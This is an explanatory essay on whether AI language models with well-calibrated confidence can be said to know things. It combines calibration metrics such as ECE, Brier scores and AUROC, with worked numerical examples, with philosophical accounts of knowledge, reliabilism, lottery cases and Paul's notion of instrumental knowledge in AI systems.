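# Whether well-calibrated AI systems know things, and what evidence would settle it

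## What calibration, knowledge and architecture mean here

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, and many people now use such programs to look things up. Suppose someone asks one what year the Suez Canal opened, and it outputs 1869 with a stated confidence of 90%. The date is correct, but whether the model knows it is a separate question, which engineers and philosophers approach differently. An engineer will test the model's calibration by checking whether the answers it marks 90% are right about nine times in ten. A philosopher will ask whether the model believes anything, what grounds it has, and whether it could just as easily have produced 1867. Arguments about how to build a system that knows more than current ones also use terms from training and architecture.

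### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so the Suez answer on its own is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. It is correct, and would have been just as correct at 55% confidence.

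No finite set of answers can show that the equation holds at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated, below it if the system is overconfident, and above it if the system is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

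Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are right, and cₖ their average confidence. Zero is the best value. The Brier score does without bins and works answer by answer:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better here too.

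Take an invented model that answers twenty factual questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | | 4.15 |

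The ECE is (10/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.10) = 0.075, and the Brier score is 4.15/20 = 0.2075. The model is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, and these errors do not cancel because ECE uses absolute gaps. The Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes raise it sharply, and the two wrong answers at 0.9 account for 1.62 of the 4.15. Twenty answers are far too few to judge the model's calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get eight or fewer out of ten right at 0.9 about a quarter of the time by chance.

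Guo and colleagues used these measures to compare a 5-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one designed in 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

### Discrimination and proper scoring rules

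A system is calibrated if its confidence figures match its overall success rate, and it discriminates well if it gives right answers higher figures than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 49 pairs and lower confidence in 14, and the other 28 are ties. Since the ties count as 14, the AUROC is (49 + 14)/91, or about 0.69.

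A system can be calibrated without discriminating at all between its right and wrong answers. A second model could get the same 13 answers right but assign a confidence of 0.65 to all twenty. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, so its confidence scores would not help a user decide which answers to double-check. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper from the company FuturixAI, reports ECE but does not use it to choose between methods. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) similarly warns that a classifier's predictions can be drawn at random and still reach an ECE near zero on a test set with equally many items in each class.

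Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A model that assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but, if it is often wrong, is badly calibrated. Platt scaling, one of the fixes that Guo and colleagues review, replaces the model's raw score z with σ(az + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It fits a and b on a separate set of answers and leaves the network unchanged. If a is positive, the scores keep their order, so calibration can improve a great deal while AUROC stays the same. No comparable fix exists for a model that assigns 0.65 to every answer, because its scores don't rank the answers at all.

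A proper scoring rule is a rule under which a forecaster expects its best score by reporting its true probability. The Brier score is one, and the proof takes a line. If an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p. Absolute error is not a proper score. When p is 0.7, the average error is 0.42 for a forecaster who reports 0.7 and 0.30 for one who reports full certainty, so forecasters score better by exaggerating. The logarithmic score is another widely used proper rule, and some developers now train models on rewards that include a proper rule.

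The Brier score also depends on discrimination, which ECE does not measure. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, as in the table, the score is exactly the sum of the average squared calibration gap and a remainder that shrinks as the bins better separate right answers from wrong ones. These parts are 0.0075 and 0.2000 for the model in the table, and 0 and 0.2275 for the model that always gives a confidence of 0.65. The uninformative model therefore has the better ECE but the worse Brier score, 0.2275 against 0.2075.

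### Three places to read a model's confidence

All these formulas take a confidence figure as given. With a language model there are several to choose from.

One source of confidence scores is token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can serve as the model's confidence in it, but they have to be combined somehow. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a method that multiplies them, while *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averages them. If an answer has three tokens, each with probability 0.9, multiplying gives 0.73 and averaging gives 0.9. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so "1869" and "in the year 1869" compete for probability even though they are the same answer.

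Another is stated confidence, the probability a model gives in words or figures when asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) elicits it by showing a model its own earlier answer and offering ten classes, from "No chance" for probabilities up to 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. The boundary between stated confidence and token probabilities is loose. A hybrid method called P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* classifies this as a token-probability method, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) treats it as a way for a model to state its confidence.

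The remaining source is agreement across repeated answers. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and a researcher can ask it twenty times and count how often each answer appears. Answer consistency is how strongly a model favours one answer. A highly consistent answer can still be a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly with high confidence.

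These readings can differ widely for the same answers. Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions that require combining several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correctness. It got 63.0% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what it would have got by claiming certainty every time. The average token probability for the same answers was about as inflated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 shows that it still carried information about which answers were wrong.

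*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) made a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The main models tested got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, so the size of the gap may not generalize to stronger ones.

Researchers have not settled which way of reading a model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* describes three conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself found that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even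 when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the reading used, and probably the questions as well.

### What knowledge usually requires

Philosophers usually start from the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it (*The Analysis of Knowledge*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

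Truth is the least disputed condition for knowledge. However sure someone is that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, they don't know it, because the canal opened in 1869. The belief condition requires outright belief, which is more than having some credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a candidate will win an election does not believe outright that she will. Outright belief is closer to a commitment, and some philosophers doubt that knowledge needs it. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets the date of Queen Elizabeth's death and most of the other answers right, evidently because he once learned them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he does not know the date.

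The justification requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If someone is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, the belief was true but the person did not know. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on the believer's internal states, such as their evidence, while externalists let facts outside the believer count.

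People sometimes use "know" in a weaker sense. A teacher who wonders how many pupils know the capital of Austria may only want to count those who write "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this lightweight knowledge and sets it aside, because most philosophers who accept it also recognise a stronger kind.

The three conditions together appear not to be enough for knowledge. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but the coins that make it true are not the ones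 he counted. Few philosophers now accept the three conditions as sufficient. Most think such cases show that knowledge excludes a certain kind of luck, but there is no general agreement on how to exclude it.

Reliabilism focuses on the process that produced a belief rather than on the believer's reasons. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it must be well above one half and may be less than 1. A related view makes reliability a direct condition of knowledge, which would let animals know things without weighing reasons. Reliability in this sense differs from calibration, because a model that assigns 55% confidence to its answers and is right 55% of the time is perfectly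 calibrated but not very reliable.

Safety is the condition that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Smith's belief fails this condition because he would have believed the same thing with nine coins in his pocket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports that defenders of the condition disagree about how strict it should be. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any similar situation, whereas Duncan Pritchard allows a few in situations that are similar but not very close.

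Nobody has a precise measure of "similar", and Williamson thinks that one may have to judge whether a person knows something in order to judge whether their belief was safe. This makes safety hard to use as a test. Arithmetic also needs an extra step, because 7 × 8 = 56 could not have been false. Pritchard therefore also considers the other beliefs that the same method would have produced. For a language model, this means asking whether the method that produced the correct product could easily have produced a wrong one for a neighbouring multiplication.

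"Epistemic standing" here means any status that makes a system's claims more than lucky guesses, from bare reliability up to full knowledge. How much of it a system gains by being well calibrated is disputed.

### Training changes and architectural changes

A training change alters the data, the objective or the reward but keeps the same type of network. For example, Damani and colleagues started two training runs from the same base model, one with a reward for correctness alone and the other with a Brier term added to that reward. An architectural change alters how the system is built, such as by giving it a separate memory, an explicit representation of uncertainty, or a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of things in the world and that the system can use to predict and plan. A bigger network of the same type is, strictly speaking, built differently,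 but this report counts a change in size as a training change because the dispute over architecture is about kinds of system.

It is not always clear whether a change is architectural. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a language model with a trained readout head, an extra component that turns the network's last internal state into probabilities over a list of options without generating any text. They compared it with the ordinary token probabilities of the same underlying model, given the same prompt. When they used both methods to judge the answers of another model in training, the readout head had an ECE of 0.074 and the ordinary token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. The change could be called architectural, because the system has a new part for expressing probabilities, or it could be described as the same type of network learning a new output format. Platt scaling doesn't fit either description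 well, because it adjusts the numbers after training and changes nothing inside the network.

Retrieval, tools and external memory cause the most confusion about what counts as architecture. In retrieval, a search component finds documents and places passages from them in the model's input. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a calculator. An external memory stores text or data outside the network for later use. People who use "architecture" to mean the neural network will say that none of these changes it, since the same network just reads a longer input. The definition above covers the whole system, so adding any of them is an architectural change. The system gains a part with its own job, and a fact can now sit in a store that people can inspect and correct. Teaching a model to use a part it already has is a training change. Many products involve both. If a model with a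 search engine answers the Suez question from a page it has just found, a believer in scale and a believer in new architectures can each claim the success, and they may disagree only about what "architecture" means.

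## Whether calibrated confidence is enough for knowledge

How much a change of training or architecture would have to add depends on how far calibration already takes a system. One line of argument takes it all the way to knowledge. Suppose that a calibrated system gives a confidence of 95% to a true statement. Then:

1. Of the statements to which the system gives 95%, about 95% are true.
2. So the process behind these confident claims is reliable.
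3. A belief that comes from a reliable process is justified.
4. The system believes this statement, and the statement is true.
5. A justified true belief is knowledge, unless it is true by the kind of luck in Gettier's cases.

The conclusion is that the system knows the statement. Whether a language model believes anything is a separate dispute, so we can assume for now that 95% confidence counts as belief. Philosophers have found reasons to doubt most of the other steps, including the first, which seems harmless but depends on which statements are counted.

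### Two calibrated systems

Imagine a list of 1,000 statements, 700 of them true, and two systems that give each statement a probability of being true.

| | Confidence | Statements | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| System B | 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| System B | 32.5% | 400 | 130 | 270 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. System A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. System B's squared errors add up to 28.5 for the first group and 87.75 for the second, giving a Brier score of about 0.116. The AUROC is 0.5 for A and 0.86 for B.

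Like the earlier model that gave 65% to everything, System A cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Calibration does not guarantee reliability, because a system can be perfectly calibrated at 55% and be right only 55% of the time.

Calibration comes closer to being enough for knowledge when confidence is high. If a calibrated system's beliefs are the statements to which it gives 95% confidence, then 95% of its beliefs are true, which is about what reliabilists ask for. But a calibrated system's average confidence has to equal the share of statements that are true, so it can be highly confident only if it distinguishes true statements from false ones well or if nearly all the statements it assesses are true. High, well-calibrated confidence is therefore evidence of reliability, though that reliability may be due to an easy set of statements.

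System B is still as confident in its 30 errors as in its 570 correct answers. That alone does not show that B fails to know the 570. A good historian may be equally sure of 600 dates and wrong about 30 of them, and few people would conclude that she knows none of the others. Whether B should be judged the same way depends on what its 95% confidence is based on.

### Calibration as the aim of a forecast

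A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) concludes that a single outcome cannot be the standard of success for personal probabilities, which express a person's own opinion, and he proposes the long record instead. The forecaster is vindicated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she said 80%, much as an outright belief is vindicated if it is true.

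Van Fraassen then asks which opinions could be vindicated. He considers a person's probabilities for some case together with further cases that the person would judge in exactly the same way. He calls the opinions potentially calibrated if some possible course of events would bring this enlarged set as close to calibration as one likes. He proves that opinions are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. For example, someone who gives 20% to rain all day and 30% to a dry day must give 50% to one or the other, because no run of weather could match all three figures otherwise. This answers John Maynard Keynes's complaint that people who explain probability by frequencies cannot say why personal opinions should obey the probability calculus.

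The result rules out incoherent opinions but no coherent ones, as van Fraassen intends, since he thinks that rationality leaves room for personal choice. A lemma in the same paper explains why Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster sorts cases into classes that do not overlap, knows the true share in each class, and announces that share. The cases given a figure r then make up all the classes with share r, so their combined share is also r. This holds however coarse the classes are. System A with one class, System B with two, and an omniscient system with a separate class for every statement would all be perfectly calibrated. Van Fraassen remarks that using a single class for all questions would "rob our judgments of all informative content".

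Teddy Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) is the standard reply, and it criticizes calibration over both long and short runs. His long-run argument uses a theorem from A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Under this theorem, a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes is practically certain that she will end up calibrated. Two forecasters who disagree about everything can both expect this, so the expectation gives neither a reason to prefer her own opinions to the other's.

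In the short run, calibration rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster has given 70% to nine events, six of which happened, and is now sure that a tenth will happen. If she says 100%, her 70% forecasts stay slightly off, since 67% of them came true. If she says 70%, she hides what she knows but gets a perfect calibration record, with seven of her ten 70% forecasts coming true. In the terms of the previous section, a calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

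Seidenfeld objects to calibration as a goal, which does not affect van Fraassen's theorem about what it takes for calibration to be possible. But his objections make it hard to treat a good calibration record as an achievement comparable to getting things right.

### Reliability theories of justified credence

Reliabilists traditionally measure reliability by counting true beliefs, but a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so a theory of reliable credence needs a different measure. Dunn argues in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that the Brier score gives the wrong results about reliability, although it seems a natural choice because it measures closeness to the truth.

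Dunn gives an example from birdwatching. One process detects a red patch in a tree and assigns 70% to its being a cardinal. Of such patches, 70% are cardinals, since berries are red too. Another process detects a blue patch and assigns only 60% to its being a blue jay, although 95% of such patches are blue jays. The blue jay process has the lower average Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, so it is more reliable on this measure. Dunn finds that absurd, because the cardinal process makes the best possible use of its clue while the blue jay process underuses a better one. He proposes that a process's reliability is just its calibration, measured by the average squared gap between each credence it assigns and the share of propositions given that credence that are true.

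System A directly challenges this proposal, and Alvin Goldman raised the same problem in 1986. A person who gives 0.7 to every proposition she has an opinion on is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them are true, but Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable. Dunn replies that we must also count the propositions to which the process would have given credences in nearby circumstances. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question. A student who has always happened to ask at the right turn has heard only truths, but her method is still unreliable. Similarly, if 70% of this list is true only by accident, System A will fail on the next list.

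But if the 70% is stable, Dunn accepts that A is perfectly reliable. He says it lacks a different virtue, refinement, which is the part of the Brier score that remains after the calibration gap is removed. A and B have no calibration gap, so refinement is their whole score. Dunn compares A's defect to that of someone who sees a tiger running towards her and believes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't, which is a reliable belief. His position is consistent, but it means that reliability gives less support to the argument from calibration to knowledge, because a system can be perfectly reliable without distinguishing between cases at all.

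Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, argues that calibration is not enough even for a justified credence. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city and announces a 20% chance every morning without looking at the weather data. She is calibrated, but if she ignores strong evidence of rain on Wednesday, her 20% for that day is unjustified. On Tang's account, a credence of x is justified if it meets two conditions. First, it rests on some ground, such as an experience or a memory, and over many similar cases about x of the statements held on that ground would be true. Second, the person has no fuller evidence on which that share would be different. Someone who seems to see an elephant but remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants fails the second condition.

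On Tang's account, whether System A's 70% credence is justified depends on A's evidence. If A's only evidence is the share of truths on the list, 70% is exactly the right credence. If A also has the information that B uses but doesn't use it, 70% is unjustified. A's scores are the same in both cases. To tell which case applies to a language model, one would have to find out what information the network holds, which no calibration score measures.

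In *What is justified credence?* (2021), Richard Pettigrew raises what he calls the Connection Problem against both Dunn and Tang. If either is right about what justification is, it is mysterious why anyone should care about it, because neither connects it to anything of value. Pettigrew's own theory is also reliabilist. *On Justified Credence* summarises it as the view that a credence is justified when it equals the ideal credence given one's evidence. If a proper scoring rule measures how good a credence is, the ideal one should be the probability that the evidence supports, so Pettigrew and Tang will probably agree on most cases. The blog version, *What is justified credence?* (2017), gives an example of a credence that both Pettigrew's and Tang's theories count as unjustified. Halim is confident of fine weather tomorrow because he has planned a garden party. Credences like his would still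 be wishful thinking even if a lucky summer made them perfectly calibrated.

These theories are incomplete in other ways. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that Tang's theory does not properly explain how justification comes in degrees. All of the theories also need to answer a question that has not yet been asked.

### Calibrated over which questions?

Suppose System B assigns 95% confidence to 600 statements, 400 about geography and 200 about medicines. All 400 geography statements are true, but only 170 of the medicine statements are, or 85%. B is then calibrated on the 600 together, but underconfident about geography and overconfident about medicines. Someone with a question about medicines should care about the 85%. But she could also divide the medicine statements into those about old medicines and those about new ones, and get two further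 figures. She could keep dividing until each class contains a single statement, where the share of true statements is either 0 or 1.

The reference-class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the class that fixes its probability. Van Fraassen describes a man in Toronto who consults an almanac and assigns a probability of 1/5 to rain or snow today, then looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and assigns 1/3 to snow. Each figure fits its reference class, but together they are incoherent because snow alone cannot be more probable than rain or snow.

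Measuring calibration across different questions together can hide worse mistakes. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days. He gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it rains or snows on 50 days, and one of the three falls on 60. Of the 200 forecasts at 30%, 60 are true, so they are perfectly calibrated, even though he gave "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which it includes.

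Agnihotri and Kapoor met this problem in practice. They fitted their judging model's confidence on 1,024 marked answers to mathematics problems. When they used it on 1,758 problems that the model in training had mostly failed before, its average confidence in an answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Some of that gap was expected, because choosing problems for past failures makes most judges look overconfident. A claim of calibration therefore means little without the set of questions it covers. Some computer scientists now ask for multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a large collection fixed in advance. This removes many ways of hiding errors, but someone still has to choose the groups.

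Reliabilists face the same difficulty with processes instead of questions. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to indefinitely many types, some reliable and some not, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists have no principled way to say which type counts. In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives the claim a credence of 0.9. She has relied on a human being, on a teacher, on her own biology teacher, and on her biology teacher speaking in a low voice. Each of these descriptions picks out a different type of process, with its own proportion of true beliefs.

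Tang borrows an answer from the philosopher William Alston. The psychological mechanism that produced Ida's credence responds to some features of what she hears and not to others. If it responds to the teacher and the subject but not to the pitch of the voice, then the cases to count are the teacher's statements about Darwin, at any pitch. Tang does not claim that this solves the whole problem. The answer assumes that a definite mechanism lies behind each belief, and Alston defends that assumption only in part.

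A researcher can at least test which features of a question affect a language model's confidence by changing the question in small ways. But the whole network computes one very large function from text to probabilities, so someone still has to decide which part of it is "the process" that produced an answer about the Suez Canal. The answer may look reliable or unreliable depending on that decision.

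### The lottery

Leaving aside the choice of class, a system's high confidence might be justified on every count and still fall short of knowledge. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the draw has taken place but the result hasn't been announced, and someone is 99.9% confident of each ticket that it lost. Of these 1,000 judgements, 999 are true, so they are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is about 0.001, far better than System B's. Yet most people deny that the holder of a losing ticket knows that it lost.

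The same problem arises for everyday claims to knowledge. In *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), John Hawthorne considers someone of modest means who says he knows he won't be able to afford a safari this year. Most people would accept this. But if he knows that, and knows that winning the lottery would pay for a safari, he should be able to work out that his ticket will lose, and most people don't think he knows his ticket will lose.

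Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper can know that a ticket lost, even if the newspaper misprints one number in 500. The ticket holder lacks that knowledge, even though the reader's belief is more likely to be wrong. So no level of justified confidence short of certainty seems to be enough for knowledge by itself. Raising System B's top figure from 95% to 99.9%, with accuracy to match, would make it much more useful but might still leave it in the ticket holder's position.

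Philosophers disagree about what the ticket holder lacks. Some say it is sensitivity, because the holder would have been just as confident of losing had the ticket won, whereas the newspaper would have printed a different number. Sensitivity is probably too strict a requirement. Ernest Sosa points out that a person who drops a rubbish bag down a chute can know that it has reached the basement, although she would believe the same if it had snagged on the way. Defenders of the safety condition say that the holder's belief could easily have been false, since a slightly different draw could have made the ticket win. Martin Smith argues instead that the difference is that a misprint would need explaining, whereas a win would not, because some ticket had to win. Others hold that the ticket holder does know, at least in conversations where nobody has mentioned the chance of winning.

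System B's calibration record on its 600 statements at 95% confidence could have arisen in two ways. B may have learned only that statements of a certain type are true 95% of the time, in which case each statement is like a lottery ticket and the 30 errors need no special explanation. Or its confidence may come from good sources for each statement, with the 30 errors due to faults such as a misprint in the training text. If B differs from the historian with her 600 dates, the difference lies in how each answer depends on the fact it reports.

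### Knowing a probability

The ticket holder seems to know something, since he would be foolish to pay much for the ticket. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that a credence can itself be knowledge, just as an outright belief can. On her account, the ticket holder's 0.999 credence that the ticket lost is knowledge if it meets conditions much like those for knowing a plain fact. This is different from knowing a further fact about chances or frequencies.

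Those conditions also exclude luck. Suppose someone reads a 70% chance of rain on a weather page that stopped updating a week ago, and today's real forecast also happens to be 70%. She has the right credence and reasonable grounds for it, but by the standards of Gettier's cases she does not know that rain is 70% likely. A calibrated system whose probabilities match the frequencies by coincidence would lack knowledge for the same reason.

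If Moss is right, a system could know something probabilistic about a statement without knowing whether the statement is true. This is an attractive description of calibrated language models, and it gives the argument from calibration a more modest conclusion that the lottery does not undermine. Oddly, though, System B could then know that each of the 600 statements is very probably true, including the 30 false ones, because it has the same 95% credence in all of them, perhaps on equally good grounds. It could know at most 570 of them to be true.

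The reference-class problem arises here too. Suppose system A gives a statement a 70% probability and system B gives the same statement 95%. Both figures match a frequency, but anyone who had B's information would reject A's figure. Either knowledge of a probability is relative to the evidence a system has, so that both systems can know the probability, or some body of evidence is privileged, and we need to say which.

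*On Justified Credence* grew out of an attempt to turn Moss's idea into a measure of degrees of knowledge. It scores a credence of x in a true statement as log₂ x, so certainty gets the best possible score, 0. It then raises the question of whether a person should get credit only up to the credence that the evidence supported. If the evidence supported 0.95, a system that claimed certainty and turned out to be right would score 0 under the original rule, but only log₂ 0.95, or about −0.07, under this proposal.

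### The underconfident expert

Calibration may not be necessary for knowledge either. Suppose a System C sorts the 1,000 statements exactly as B does but assigns 60% where B assigns 95%, and 20% where B assigns 32.5%. Its ECE is 0.26, which is very poor, but its AUROC is the same as B's, and its Brier score of 0.196 is better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated System A.

C's underconfidence matters to users. Suppose that checking a statement costs £1 and always reveals the truth, and that acting on a false statement costs £10. A's figures imply an expected loss of £3 on each unchecked statement, so the user checks all 1,000 and pays £1,000. B's figures imply an expected loss of only 50p on each of the 600 confident statements. The user accepts those, loses £300 on the 30 errors and pays £400 to check the rest, a total of £700. C's figures imply an expected loss of £4 on each of the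 same 600 statements, so the user checks everything and again pays £1,000. Calibration secures this kind of benefit because people can use it to judge how much to rely on a claim and how many errors to expect if they do, although it doesn't show them which claims are false.

Someone could turn C into B by replacing 60% with 95% and 20% with 32.5%. They would need a record of how often C is right, but no new information about geography or medicines. C therefore seems to lack only knowledge of its own reliability. If ordinary reliabilism is correct and C believes the 600 statements outright, it is as well placed to know them as B is, because the same share of them is true in both cases.

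On Dunn's theory, C's credences are less justified than B's, for the same reason that the blue jay process ranks below the cardinal one. Yet a birdwatcher who recognises blue jays correctly 95% of the time, but says "probably, but I'm not sure", seems to know a blue jay when she sees one. Much depends on whether she really is that unsure or is only speaking cautiously. If she really is no more than 60% sure, on the usual analysis she does not believe outright that the bird is a blue jay, and so does not know it. Radford would disagree, as he did about Albert, who thought his correct answers in the history quiz were guesses.

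## The view that reliable AI systems already know some things

Philosophers developed most of their standards for knowledge with people in mind, but L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, uses a broader one. In *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (*Journal of Neuroscience*, January 2026), she says that ants and worms know things and argues that AI systems can have a limited kind of knowledge too. Her argument is perhaps the strongest case that present systems already know something.

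### Information that guides action

Paul takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker the idea that knowledge is information that guides action. Roughly, a creature's internal state carries information about a fact if the state would have been different had the fact been different, and it guides action if the creature's behaviour depends on it. A desert ant that has zigzagged far from its nest in search of food can run almost straight home because its nervous system has tracked the directions and distances it covered. The roundworm *C. elegans* moves towards the salt concentration at which it last found food. Neither animal could give a reason for what it does.

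This idea gives sensible results for System A and the lottery ticket holder, because neither one's confidence depends on the facts in question. But if "information" means exactly this dependence, the idea is the same as the sensitivity condition, which the rubbish chute example suggests is too strict. A defender of the idea needs a somewhat looser notion of information.

Paul uses the term "instrumental knowledge" for the knowledge that AI systems can have. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, had already attributed it to language models and defined it by a set of abilities. A further question is whether models also have the "worldly" knowledge that people have, which may require a world model.

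Paul adapts the traditional conditions for knowledge to fit AI systems. She replaces ordinary belief with instrumental belief, which a system has, roughly, if it holds the information and uses it in what it does. The system need not feel any conviction. Her standard of justification is "proper use". Such a standard could work the way it does for a compass, whose reading deserves trust when someone holds it level and away from magnets, even if the compass has no reasons for the reading. A system then knows something if the information is true, the system instrumentally believes it, and the belief meets the standard of proper use.

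Paul's example is Koraku-en, a landscape garden in the Japanese city of Okayama. Suppose someone asks a language model where the garden is, and the model answers "Okayama". The answer is true, so the first condition holds. A single answer is weak evidence of even an instrumental belief, but the evidence is stronger if the model also recommends a train to Okayama, rejects a claim that the garden is in Kyoto, and mentions that the city's castle is just across the river. The third condition also seems to hold, since people use these systems to answer plain questions about famous places. If the user had instead asked for a story in which the garden is in Kyoto, the model would write something false about the garden, but nobody should treat that as a reading of the instrument.

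The name complicates this case a little, because Tokyo also has a Korakuen garden, Koishikawa Korakuen, next to a baseball stadium. If someone asks how to get to "the Korakuen garden by the stadium" and the model still sends them to Okayama, its earlier answer may have come from a strong association between the words "Korakuen" and "Okayama". In terms of the safety condition, the model could easily have been wrong about a very similar question. A model that can tell the two gardens apart has a better claim to know where each one is.

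Paul concedes that AI systems are still unreliable in some contexts. This limits how much they know, but it doesn't show that they know nothing. If someone carries a homing ant ten metres to one side, it will run the same course and miss the nest by about ten metres. This is unlikely to change the minds of people who think that ants know their way home. Similarly, a model could know where famous gardens are but be very unreliable about the opening hours of small ones.

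However, the concession raises a problem for the idea of proper use. If "proper use" just means use in contexts where the system turns out to be right, the standard is empty, because any system is reliable there. A compass maker can list in advance what disturbs a compass and explain why. Nobody can yet write such a list for a language model in much detail, and anyone who tries will have to decide which contexts to group together, which is the generality problem again. Even without a list, a model's confidence could help users see where proper use ends. For this to work, the confidence must be lower on questions the model tends to get wrong, which takes discrimination as well as calibration.

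### Thermometers and thermostats

A thermometer is reliable, and it knows nothing. So if reliability is what gives language models their knowledge, something seems to have gone wrong.

Stalnaker's idea excludes the plain thermometer, which carries information about the temperature but does nothing with it. The thermostat is harder to exclude because it turns the heating on when the room falls below 18 degrees, so information about the temperature guides its behavior. One could accept that a thermostat knows the temperature in a very thin sense, though many people would take this implication as a reason to reject the theory.

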